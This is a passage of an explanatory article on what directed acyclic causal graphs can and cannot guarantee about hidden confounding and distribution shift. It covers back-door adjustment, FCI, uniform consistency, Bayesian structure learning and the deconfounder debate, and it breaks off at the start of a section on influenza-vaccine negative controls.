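# What causal graphs can and cannot guarantee about hidden confounding and distribution shift

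## What an acyclic causal graph claims

In a causal graph, points stand for variables and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. Epidemiologists, economists and machine-learning researchers use these graphs to work out from non-experimental data what an experiment would have found. The idea goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) names two later books as particularly influential, one by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (2000) and one by Judea Pearl (2009).

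Most of these graphs are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), meaning that no path of arrows returns to the variable where it began. People who build statistical models often expect a DAG to protect them against confounding and distribution shift. Confounding occurs when a common cause of two variables makes them vary together, even if neither affects the other. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Whether a DAG can protect against either depends on what a person asserts by drawing it, which is more than the absence of loops.

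### The equations behind the arrows

Behind the graph stands a structural causal model (SCM), which is a list of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes, which the literature calls its parents, and of a noise term U for everything the model leaves out:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a gas grill, leaving out noise. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame if it is on the grill. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. It contains less information than the equations because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not how.

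An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and keeps every other equation. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low whatever the knob and the igniter are doing. In the model, "flame = low" replaces the flame's equation. The meat now cooks differently, but the gas level stays the same. On the graph, the arrows into the flame disappear and the arrows out of it remain. Pearl writes do(X=x) for setting X to x from outside in this way. P(y | x) describes outcomes among the cases where X happened to be x, whereas P(y | do(x)) describes the outcomes that would follow if someone set X to x for everybody. When the two differ, the usual reason is confounding.

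Probability enters through the noise terms. If the graph is acyclic and the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables breaks up into a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Each factor describes one mechanism, i.e. how one variable responds to its direct causes. Intervening on a variable replaces its factor and leaves the others unchanged. The hoped-for protections against hidden confounding and distribution shift are both derived from this formula.

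### Reading independences off the graph

A graph with missing arrows has testable consequences because the factorisation makes some variables independent given the values of certain others. The rule for finding these conditional independences is d-separation, which Hitchcock (2010) defines in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* using paths. A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if Z blocks every path between them at some variable on the path. Whether Z blocks a path at a given variable depends on how the path's arrows meet there.

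In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), A and C are dependent, but adding B to Z blocks the path and makes them independent. In a collider (A → B ← C), A and C are independent until we condition on B or on anything that B affects.

The tutorial *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* illustrates colliders with Pearl's thought experiment about a sprinkler that turns on at random, whatever the weather. The sprinkler and rain are independent, and either one wets the grass. But someone who sees wet grass and a sprinkler that is off can conclude that it has probably rained. Wet grass is a collider, a common effect of sprinkler and rain, and looking only at cases where the grass is wet makes the two dependent. For the same reason, a statistician who adjusts for every available column can introduce bias, so a graph is as useful for deciding which variables to leave out of a regression as for deciding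 which to include.

A longer path is blocked if any one point on it is blocked. El Bouchattaoui (2025) works through the path X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ → X₄ → X₅ in the doctoral thesis *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données longitudinales*. Seven of the eight ways to condition on the three middle variables, including conditioning on none, block the path. Conditioning on X₂ alone leaves the path open, because it opens the collider and does not block the path at X₃ or X₄.

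Different graphs can imply the same independences. The chain A → B → C, its reversal A ← B ← C, and the fork A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and tests of independence cannot distinguish them, however large the sample. The collider A → B ← C implies a different independence pattern, which no other DAG on these variables shares. If we know the time order of the variables and there are no hidden common causes, then under mild further conditions only one graph fits the distribution.

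Inferring a graph from data requires another assumption, faithfulness, which is that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. Without it, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any data, because d-separation guarantees independences but never dependences. Faithfulness fails when influences cancel. If X raises Z directly and lowers it by exactly the same amount through Y, then X and Z look unrelated although X causes Z. For linear models, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the coefficients producing an exact cancellation have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce one with probability zero. But in a finite sample, a near-cancellation can look just like an exact one. It therefore seems right to treat faithfulness as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, as a methodological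 principle that favors graphs that imply an observed independence over graphs that merely allow it.

### Acyclicity and causal sufficiency

The factorisation requires both an acyclic graph and independent noise terms. Discussions of DAGs often conflate these conditions, although they rule out different things.

Acyclicity excludes feedback but implies nothing about hidden causes. If price affects demand and demand affects price within the same model, the arrows form a loop and the graph is not a DAG. In an acyclic model, one can compute the variables in order, causes before effects, so every draw of the noise terms gives each variable exactly one value and the whole model has exactly one joint distribution. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) explains that a cyclic model may have no solution, or several solutions with different distributions.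 For example, the equations X = Y + 1 and Y = X have no solution, while X = Y and Y = X have infinitely many. Even a cyclic model with a unique solution can lose it when someone intervenes on a variable. The paper also notes that feedback loops are common in many fields of application, so acyclicity is a real restriction on what a graph can describe.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of the recorded variables is also recorded, which excludes hidden confounders. El Bouchattaoui lists it separately from acyclicity and states it as the condition that the noise terms are jointly independent. If the model omits a common cause, its influence enters the noise terms of both its effects, so those terms vary together. In the five-variable path above, X₁, X₂ and X₄ on their own are not causally sufficient, because X₃ affects both X₂ and X₄.

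Acyclicity and causal sufficiency, the absence of hidden common causes, do not imply each other. Researchers who suspect hidden confounders draw a double-headed arrow between the affected variables, and the graph is still acyclic. For example, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) assumes an acyclic graph and allows confounding within it. People probably confuse the two conditions because of a drawing convention. In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a graph without double-headed arrows represents a system without hidden common causes. Anyone who draws a plain DAG over the columns of a data set has therefore assumed causal sufficiency, perhaps without realizing it, and checking the graph for cycles does not test that assumption.

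Sufficiency is convenient to assume because conclusions are much weaker without it. Suppose A and C are independent but become dependent conditional on B. Under sufficiency, A and C must both be causes of B. If hidden causes are possible, the same pattern also fits A ↔ B ↔ C, where neither A nor C affects B. Experiments that intervene on one variable at a time can always recover the complete graph eventually if there are no hidden common causes, but they may not be enough if there are some.

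### What to adjust for

The argument that a causal graph guards against confounding rests on the back-door criterion. To estimate the effect of X on Y, one looks for a set Z of recorded variables that contains no effects of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. These paths, called back-door paths, can make X and Y associated even if X has no effect on Y.

In the simplest case there is one confounder, u, and Pearl (2014), in the slides of a keynote lecture, derives the formula for it in a few lines. The joint distribution factorises as P(u) P(x | u) P(y | x, u). An intervention on X removes the factor P(x | u), because u no longer has any say in the value of X. Summing what is left over u gives the adjustment formula:

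P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same sum:

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

Adjustment differs from the raw comparison only in how it weights each group. It uses the group's share of the whole population, while the raw comparison uses the group's share of those who got x.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Of 1,000 patients, half are young and half are old. Doctors treat 80% of the young and 20% of the old. The treatment has no effect, and 90% of the young and 50% of the old recover with or without it.

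| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Old | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

The raw recovery rates are 82% with treatment and 58% without, a gap of 24 points that arises only because the treated group contains more young people. Adjustment weights the young and old by their population shares of one half each, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% both with and without treatment, and the difference is correctly zero.

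If the data include age, someone who started from the wrong graph could find the mistake. Treatment and recovery are independent given age, which rules out any faithful graph with an arrow between them. Three graphs remain: the fork with age in the middle and the two chains through age. The chains can be ruled out because neither treatment nor recovery can change a person's age.

Now suppose that nobody recorded age. The data set has two columns, and the natural graph is "treatment → recovery", which is acyclic. No independence test on these data could reject it, because a graph that joins its only two variables implies no independence. Faithfulness also holds, because treatment and recovery are associated. The graph has no back-door path, so the empty set meets the back-door criterion. The formula then returns the raw difference of 24 points as the treatment's effect, although the treatment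 has no effect, and a larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

A recorded confounder can still leave some confounding if it is measured too coarsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a continuous common cause may account for an association when a coarse version of it, such as "high" or "low", does not. For example, if recovery and treatment both vary smoothly with age, a column that only records whether patients are over or under 60 will leave some confounding within each age group. The graph would look the same with this column as with exact age.

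### What should persist

The argument about distribution shift starts from the same factorisation. If each factor describes a separate process, then a change such as a new prescribing rule should alter one factor and leave the others unchanged, and a model built on the unchanged factors would keep working. An intervention leaves the other factors unchanged by definition, since do(X=x) means replacing one equation and keeping the rest. But it is an empirical assumption that data from a new hospital will differ in only one factor, and the graph alone does not specify which mechanisms will change.

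Kostin and colleagues consider domains (separate sources of data, such as two patient populations) that share a causal graph but differ in the mechanisms of some variables, called the shift set. They mark these variables in the graph by adding an extra node with an arrow to each one. If a group of features d-separates the outcome from the extra node, the distribution of the outcome given those features is the same in both domains, and researchers call a predictor built on them invariant.

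Kostin and colleagues illustrate this by predicting skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms, in two populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one group of symptoms arises. A predictor that uses only the causes carries over to the new population, provided the mechanism of the cancer itself has not changed. Adding the other group of symptoms could improve the predictor, but this is safe only if their mechanism is also the same in the new population. Kostin and colleagues stress that no amount of data from the first population can establish that it is.

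There is a standard vocabulary for the ways in which the data can change, with X now standing for all the recorded features and Y for the outcome:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A clinic starts to see older patients, and patients of a given age fare as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. An illness becomes more common, and its symptoms remain what they were.
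- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, so that the same recorded features now go with a different distribution of outcomes.

The categories overlap, because label shift can also change P(Y | X). Suppose an illness (Y) gives 90% of its sufferers a fever (X), and 10% of everyone else has a fever too. Now the share of people with the illness rises from 1% to 20%. By Bayes' rule, this label shift raises the probability that a feverish person has the illness from about 8% to about 69%.

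Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on which variables are recorded. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of ages as in the table but decides on treatment by tossing a coin. Age and treatment affect recovery as before, and only P(treatment | age) differs. If both hospitals record age, this is covariate shift, and a model that predicts recovery from age and treatment is as accurate for each kind of patient as before. If neither records age, the recovery rate falls from 82% to 70% among the treated and rises from 58% to 70% among the untreated, which is concept shift. A predictor that relied on "treatment → recovery" as a stable mechanism would fail at the second hospital because it omits age, the same omission that biased the estimate of the treatment's effect.

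### Learning the graph from data

So far, somebody has drawn the graph from knowledge of the subject. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn it from the data instead. A university course by Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier sorts the main ones into constraint-based, score-based and noise-based methods. Constraint-based methods test for conditional independence. The PC algorithm, for example, starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line when it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then uses colliders to orient as many arrows as it can, so its output is a Markov equivalence class. Score-based methods search for the graph with the best score, which measures how well the graph fits the data, usually with a deduction for extra arrows. The number of possible graphs grows too quickly for an exhaustive search, so one method, NOTEARS, turns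 the ban on cycles into a smooth penalty and searches by ordinary numerical optimisation. Noise-based methods make assumptions about the form of the equations. When effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the distribution determines nothing beyond the equivalence class. With linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, it determines the whole graph, including the direction of a single arrow between two variables. The same is true for almost all nonlinear functions with additive noise. These results require exact knowledge of the distribution, which no finite sample provides. The standard forms of these methods also assume causal sufficiency, but some methods, of which the FCI algorithm is the best known, do not.

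## A hidden common cause that the data cannot reveal

In the two-column version of the patient data, age produced a 24-point difference between treated and untreated patients, but nothing in the columns showed that age was the cause. Two continuous measurements reveal no more about a hidden cause than two yes-or-no answers do if the measurements are normally distributed. A single correlation between them is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

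Omissions of this kind are common. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) gives the example of medical records, where privacy concerns often restrict access to patients' socioeconomic status, which can affect both their treatment and their health.

### One correlation, four effects

Suppose X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. These numbers fix the whole joint distribution, so even an unlimited sample contains nothing further to learn. Let U be a possible hidden cause, also with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the equations be

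X = aU + noise

Y = bX + cU + noise

*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) uses this model with X as the number of cigarettes smoked in a year, Y as a later measure of disease, and the hidden variable U as everything that might cause both. The effect of X on Y is b, the amount by which Y rises if someone raises X by one unit. The correlation between X and Y is b + ac, because U adds ac, its effect on X times its effect on Y.

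The data fix only the sum b + ac. Here are four ways to reach 0.8:

| Effect of X on Y (b) | Effect of U on X (a) | Effect of U on Y (c) | Correlation (b + ac) | Mean of Y among cases with X = 1 | Mean of Y under do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | no U needed | no U needed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.3 + 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 + 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

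In each row, the noise terms bring the variances of X and Y up to 1. In the last row, for example, X and U together give Y a variance of 0.01 + 1 − 0.18 = 0.83, so the noise in Y has variance 0.17. All four rows therefore produce the same joint distribution. They differ under do(X=1) because the intervention removes X's equation and leaves U with its mean of 0, so the mean of Y is b.

All four graphs are acyclic. As with the two-column patient data, no independence test could reject a graph with an arrow from X to Y. The arrow could even run from Y to X, and then setting X would not change Y.

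Outside knowledge about U narrows the range of possible values for b. The variance of the noise in Y is 0.36 − (b − 0.8)²(1/a² − 1), which cannot be negative. If we know that U accounts for at most half the variance of X (a² ≤ 0.5), then b must lie between 0.2 and 1.4. For b to be zero, U would have to account for at least 64% of the variance of X. This is a simple sensitivity analysis, one of the options Robins and colleagues list for observational studies. But the limit on a has to come from knowledge of the subject, because the data are the same for every value of a, and b can take any value if a can be arbitrarily close to 1.

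The problem also arises with distributions that aren't normal. For two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, Robins and colleagues construct a hidden variable that determines both, with one value for each of their four combinations. Choosing the probability of each value can reproduce any joint distribution of X and Y without any effect of X on Y. Non-Gaussian noise does not reliably solve the problem either. *DAG DECORation* (2025) warns that hidden confounders can destroy the guarantees that depend on such noise, and describes learning from Gaussian data with hidden confounding as still largely an open problem.

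### When other variables expose the hidden cause

More recorded variables can help. Suppose the data also include Z₁, which affects X, and Z₂, which affects Y. X and Y share a hidden cause U, and neither affects the other:

X = 0.6 Z₁ + 0.7 U + noise

Y = 0.6 Z₂ + 0.7 U + noise

Again every variable has variance 1, and X and Y have a correlation of 0.49. If this correlation arose because X affects Y, Z₁ would affect Y through X. Z₁ and Y would then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.49 ≈ 0.29, which would vanish once we conditioned on X. With the hidden cause, Z₁ and Y are uncorrelated, but they have a partial correlation of about −0.42 given X, because X is a collider on the path Z₁ → X ← U → Y. A sample of a few hundred would be enough to tell these two patterns apart. The same reasoning with Z₂ rules out an effect of Y on X.

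No DAG over the four recorded variables implies exactly these independences. Such a DAG would have to join Z₁ to X, X to Y, and Y to Z₂, and no other pairs. Since Z₁ and Y are independent, X must be a collider between them, so the arrow between X and Y must point into X. Since Z₂ and X are independent, Y must also be a collider, so the same arrow must point into Y, which is impossible because an arrow in a DAG points only one way. A DAG with an additional arrow from Z₁ to Y could reproduce the distribution only if the direct influence of Z₁ on Y exactly cancelled its influence through X, which faithfulness excludes.

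More generally, DAGs are not closed under marginalization (Agrawal, Squires and colleagues, 2021, *The DeCAMFounder*). If we stop observing some of a DAG's variables, there is often no DAG over the rest that represents the remaining independences.

The usual remedy is latent projection, which turns a DAG with hidden variables into a graph over the recorded ones. The projection contains A → B if A affects B directly or through hidden variables alone. It contains a bidirected edge, A ↔ B, if A and B have a hidden common cause that affects each of them directly or through hidden variables alone. The four-variable example becomes Z₁ → X ↔ Y ← Z₂. A pair can have both kinds of edge, as X and Y do in the second and fourth rows of the table. The rule for reading independences off the graph stays the same, so X is a collider in Z₁ → X ↔ Y because both edges have an arrowhead at X.

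### How FCI reaches its graph

Latent projection starts from a known graph. The FCI algorithm (short for Fast Causal Inference) tries to recover as much of the structure as it can from independence tests alone, and it allows for hidden causes throughout. In its output, an arrowhead at B on the line between A and B means that B does not cause A. A tail at A means that A does cause B. A circle means that the independences do not settle which mark belongs there. On the four-variable example, the algorithm runs as follows:

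1. FCI joins every pair of variables with a line that has a circle at each end. That makes six lines.
2. It removes a line when it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent, and it records the set. Z₁ and Z₂, Z₁ and Y, and Z₂ and X are independent without conditioning on anything, so it removes those three lines. Z₁ o–o X o–o Y o–o Z₂ remains.
3. It considers each pair of unjoined variables with a common neighbor. If the neighbor is not in the recorded set, it must be a collider. FCI did not need X to make Z₁ and Y independent, so both lines at X receive an arrowhead there. It did not need Y to make X and Z₂ independent, so both lines at Y receive an arrowhead there. The line between X and Y now has an arrowhead at each end.
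4. It tests the remaining lines again with larger conditioning sets and then repeats step 3. In this example nothing changes.
5. It applies a list of further rules until none of them changes a mark. For instance, if A has an arrowhead into B, the line from B to C has a circle at B, and A and C are not joined, then B must cause C. Otherwise B would have been a collider, and step 3 would have marked it. No rule applies here.

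The result is Z₁ o→ X ↔ Y ←o Z₂. The arrowheads between X and Y show that neither causes the other, so they must share a hidden cause (assuming that sample selection did not create the association). The circle at Z₁ remains because Z₁ might affect X or only share a hidden cause with it. If we had given FCI only X and Y, it would have returned X o–o Y, which leaves open whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or they share a hidden cause.

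Step 4 is the main difference from PC. Without hidden causes, if some set separates two variables, the direct causes of one of them also do, but with hidden causes the set may have to include variables further away. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) explains that the right candidates depend on the true graph, which is unknown, so FCI uses its provisional arrowheads to compute a larger set that is certain to include them. This can take a lot of computation, since the number of tests grows quickly with the size of that set. For step 5, *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) recounts that the original rules found every arrowhead the independences determine but not every tail. Later work added six rules, and with perfect knowledge of the independences the full algorithm finds every arrowhead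 and tail they determine.

FCI can also rule out a hidden cause. Suppose we know that Z₁ comes before X and X comes before Y. If we find that Z₁ and Y are dependent but become independent given X, then X affects Y and no hidden cause is shared by X and Y, because a hidden cause would make X a collider and leave Z₁ and Y dependent given X. Robins and colleagues use this as their example of deducing causation from observational data.

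But FCI cannot detect the hidden cause in a common situation, where X and Y share a hidden cause and X also affects Y. Z₁ and Y are then dependent whether or not we condition on X, and the only remaining independences are between Z₂ and the pair (Z₁, X). An ordinary DAG with arrows Z₁ → X, X → Y, Z₁ → Y and Z₂ → Y implies exactly the same independences. We could detect the confounding only if we already knew that Z₁ has no direct effect on Y. So FCI can detect the hidden cause when it accounts for the whole association between X and Y, but can miss it when it only exaggerates a real effect, which is probably the more common worry in practice.

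Some traces of hidden causes are not conditional independences at all. Take the chain A → B → C → D, with a hidden cause of B and D. No set of recorded variables makes A and D independent, so FCI joins them. The graph nevertheless implies that the quantity

Σ_b P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a)

does not depend on a. The sum equals P(d | do(c)), and A can influence D only through C once someone has set C by hand. An additional arrow from A to D would leave the conditional independences the same but would generally break this equality. Restrictions of this kind are called Verma constraints, after Thomas Verma. They provide an additional test when the variables happen to be arranged in this way, but FCI does not use them, and with only X and Y recorded there are none.

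### Why no sample size is large enough

FCI draws its firm conclusions from correlations that are exactly zero, but a finite sample can only show that a correlation is close to zero. The hidden cause makes this difference much more serious than it is in ordinary statistics.

Robins and colleagues use the smoking model to show why. If the hidden cause raises smoking by a = 0.9 and lowers disease by c = −0.8, and smoking raises disease by b = 0.72, the correlation between smoking and disease is b + ac = 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. Faithfulness excludes this exact cancellation, so someone who assumes it and finds zero correlation may conclude that smoking has no effect on disease. If the correlation is not zero, the procedure returns "no conclusion", since the association might come from an effect of smoking, a hidden cause or both.

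Now let b be 0.725. The correlation is 0.005, so the distribution is faithful and our assumptions allow it. In a sample of 10,000, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss it more than nine times out of ten, and the procedure would report no effect when the true effect is large. A sample of a million would detect a correlation of 0.005, but it would usually miss the correlation of 0.0005 that results when b is 0.7205. For any sample size, our assumptions allow some distribution with a large effect and a correlation too small to detect.

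A test is pointwise consistent if, for each possible distribution, the chance of a wrong verdict goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size can keep the chance of error low for all the distributions, leaving aside effects smaller than some chosen size. Robins and colleagues prove that when a hidden confounder is possible, there are pointwise consistent tests of whether X has no effect on Y, but no uniformly consistent ones. The sample size a pointwise consistent test needs depends on the unknown distribution, so a researcher can never tell whether the sample is large enough. There are also no valid confidence intervals that narrow down to the true effect. The result holds for any test, including Bayesian and score-based ones, and for linear normal models the paper proves that recording more variables does not help if there may still be hidden ones. A randomized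 experiment avoids the problem because it removes the arrow from the hidden cause to X, so the effect equals an ordinary difference between groups.

*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) notes that the negative result for learning causal structure holds even without hidden causes if the time order of the variables is unknown.

One response is to assume more than faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, study linear models in which any two variables that the graph leaves connected must have a partial correlation above some fixed size λ. Setting λ = 0.01 rules out the smoking model with b = 0.725. Under this assumption the usual algorithms are uniformly consistent, at least when there are no hidden confounders, a restriction that Zhang and Spirtes argue is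 not essential. But the assumption also rules out genuinely weak effects, and it is hard to believe that epidemiological data contain none. Zhang and Spirtes also offer a milder version, which they consider more plausible and which only requires that small correlations mean small effects. It requires changes to the algorithms, which then return "no conclusion" more often.

How much to worry depends on how likely near-cancellations are. If we spread our prior smoothly over the coefficients and give the absence of confounding a fixed positive probability, the troublesome distributions take up a shrinking share of the prior as the sample grows, and a Bayesian test converges. If the prior probability of no confounding is tiny compared with the sample size, the test never reaches a decision. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to assign an appreciable prior probability to there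 being no hidden common cause. Doing so seems to me too generous for smoking and disease, or for most pairs of variables in a health record.

### Bayesian learning when the graph leaves out the hidden cause

Bayesian structure learning usually assumes causal sufficiency. It assigns a posterior probability to every DAG over the recorded variables, and researchers use these probabilities to judge how much to trust each arrow. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) examines what happens to these probabilities in linear models with Gaussian noise when a hidden variable affects two recorded variables that have no arrow between them.

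The score weighs the improvement in fit from an extra arrow against a penalty for the extra parameter. With N observations, it favors a false arrow between the two variables once their partial correlation, given the recorded causes of the variable that the arrow points to, exceeds a threshold ρ, where

ρ² = 1 − N^(−1/N), so that ρ ≈ √(log N / N) for large N

This gives about 0.21 for 100 observations, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.004 for a million. With more data, less confounding is needed to produce a false finding, even though more data normally make false findings less likely. The score is working correctly, because the two variables are dependent and a DAG over the recorded variables can only express that with an arrow.

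Beyond the threshold, the effect on the other arrows depends on the colliders nearby. One example is the collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ with a hidden cause of X₁ and X₃. Without the hidden cause, this collider is the only DAG that fits, so the posterior concentrates on it. The hidden cause adds a false arrow between X₁ and X₃, so every pair now has an arrow. All six orderings of the three variables then fit equally well, and the probability of the true arrow X₁ → X₂ falls to about one half. Ghosh and colleagues call this noisy failure, since the researcher can at least take the low probabilities as a warning.

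If we add a fourth variable with an arrow X₄ → X₁, then without the hidden cause the data cannot determine the direction of this arrow, so it has a probability of one half. With the hidden cause, the false arrow X₃ → X₁ creates a new collider, X₄ → X₁ ← X₃, and only one DAG has the highest score. The probabilities of the true arrow X₄ → X₁ and the false arrow X₃ → X₁ both rise towards one, a silent failure in which the confounding makes the learned graph look more reliable.

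To check the account, Ghosh and colleagues simulated graphs with five variables, which are small enough to compute the posterior exactly. They used 5,000 observations per data set and 200 data sets for each of four types of graph. The table gives average probabilities without and with the hidden cause:

| Colliders near the confounded pair | Failure | True arrows | False arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
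| Present, and the false arrow can preserve or add to them | Silent | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 |
| Present, and the false arrow removes some | Noisy | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| Absent, and the false arrow can create some | Silent | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
| Absent, and the false arrow creates none | Noisy | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 |

The label "noisy" doesn't quite fit the last row. Confidence in the true arrows was already low without the hidden cause and hardly changed when it was added, so a researcher would have no reason to take the low confidence as a sign of confounding.

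Confounding can also produce more than one false arrow, although the account assumes that one is enough to absorb it. The extra arrows can involve variables outside the confounded pair. In the example with Z₁ and Z₂, adding X → Y implies that Z₁ and Y are independent given X, but their partial correlation given X is −0.42. With enough data, the graph would therefore score better with a second false arrow from Z₁ to Y (or from Z₂ to X, if the first ran from Y to X).

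### Recovering the hidden cause from many variables

Another approach is to estimate the hidden cause and adjust for it. This requires additional assumptions, and the best-known proposals assume that the hidden cause affects many recorded variables.

Wang and Blei proposed the deconfounder in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) for studies of many possible causes of one outcome, such as many drugs or genetic variants. The analyst first fits a factor model, in which an unobserved variable accounts for all the dependence among the causes. The analyst then uses the model to estimate this variable for each person and adjusts for the estimate, called the substitute confounder, as if it were a measured confounder. Wang and Blei argue that a confounder that affects several causes makes them dependent, so a variable that accounts for all of their dependence must capture every such confounder.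 Analysts can check how well the factor model fits. The method assumes that no confounder affects only one cause, because such a confounder would not create dependence among the causes.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object that the conclusion does not follow. Causes that are independent of one another given the substitute may still depend on how the person would have fared without them. One of their counterexamples can be read as a story about two drugs that have no effect. Each patient takes each drug with probability one half, independently of the other drug. The patients who take exactly one drug happen to be those who would recover without treatment, and nobody else recovers. Because the drugs are already independent, the factor model gives the analyst nothing to adjust for. Recovery is also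 unrelated to each drug considered separately. But all patients who take exactly one drug recover and no others do, so the analyst would conclude that each drug always works unless the patient also takes the other.

*Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) develops a different objection, which it credits to D'Amour. Without further restrictions on the model, the data do not determine the effects even if the factor model is right. In a linear model with ten causes, the data supply ten covariances between a cause and the outcome, but there are eleven unknowns, namely the ten effects of the causes and the effect of the hidden variable on the outcome. For each value of the hidden variable's effect, within limits, some set of ten effects fits the data perfectly. The earlier equation b + ac = 0.8 is the same problem with one cause.

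In a reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei maintained that the foundations were intact but listed limitations. The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one cause, it reduces bias but increases variance, and it can't be used on causes that affect one another. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) added two assumptions, which Ogburn and colleagues agree are enough for the factor model to control for confounding. Roughly, the hidden variable must follow a factor model, and the causes must fully determine that variable as their number grows without limit. But then the hidden variable is a function of the causes, so we can no longer change the causes while holding it fixed. Asking for the average outcome at a combination of causes and hidden variable that this function rules out is like asking for the average outcome among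 people with A = 1 and A² = 10.

Ogburn and colleagues do not dispute that factor models sometimes work. In genetics, for example, kinship shapes both the genetic variants and the outcome, and a factor model that captures kinship can remove the resulting confounding. The model works because it captures kinship, and the independence it produces among the variants is only a by-product. An analyst therefore needs a reason from outside the data to believe that such a shared structure exists and that the factor model has found it.

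DeCAMFounder, by Agrawal and colleagues, applies a similar idea to learning the graph itself. It assumes that each variable is a sum of possibly nonlinear functions of its recorded and hidden causes, plus Gaussian noise. The hidden causes must be pervasive, each affecting many recorded variables, while the graph among the recorded variables must be sparse. Under these conditions the hidden causes dominate the shared variation. For instance, if one hidden variable gives each pair of 100 variables a correlation of 0.49, the largest principal component has a variance of about 49.5 and each of the others only 0.51. The method uses the leading components to estimate the part of each variable that comes from the hidden causes, then accounts for that part when scoring DAGs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the method recovers a correct causal ordering as the data grow, and report that it outperforms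 existing methods on simulated and real data.

The pervasiveness assumption excludes the hidden cause in most of this section's examples. A hidden variable that affects only two of the 100 variables produces a principal component no larger than an ordinary arrow between those two would. With X and Y alone, the first component accounts for 90% of the total variance in all four rows of the opening table, including the row without a hidden cause. Sparsity also matters, because a recorded variable that affects most of the others could produce the same dominant component as a pervasive hidden cause, and the method might then remove real effects as if they were confounding.

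The deconfounder assumes that no hidden confounder affects only a single cause. Chen, Shen and Pan (2025), in *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data*, point out that when there is only one cause, this means assuming no hidden confounders at all. Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Don’t Confound Yourself*, instead assumes that separate causal mechanisms carry no information about one another, so a pattern linking them can indicate a hidden variable. Kaltenpoth looks for such patterns both within one model and in how mechanisms change between data sets. A researcher with a single correlation of 0.8 has neither kind of pattern to examine, and would need to collect, for example, a negative control (an outcome that the treatment cannot affect) or data from several environments.

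## Negative controls and the influenza vaccine in older people

Cohort studies used to report that older people vaccinated against influenza were about half as likely to die over the winter as those who were unvaccinated. *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people* compares this figure with estimates that influenza causes only about 5% of winter deaths, which is the most that even a perfect vaccine could prevent. Health was probably a hidden confounder, since healthier people might be both more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to die. But records of vaccination and winter deaths alone could not show how much of the difference was due to health, just as a single correlation of 0.8 was compatible with several effects.

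### Deaths before the influenza season

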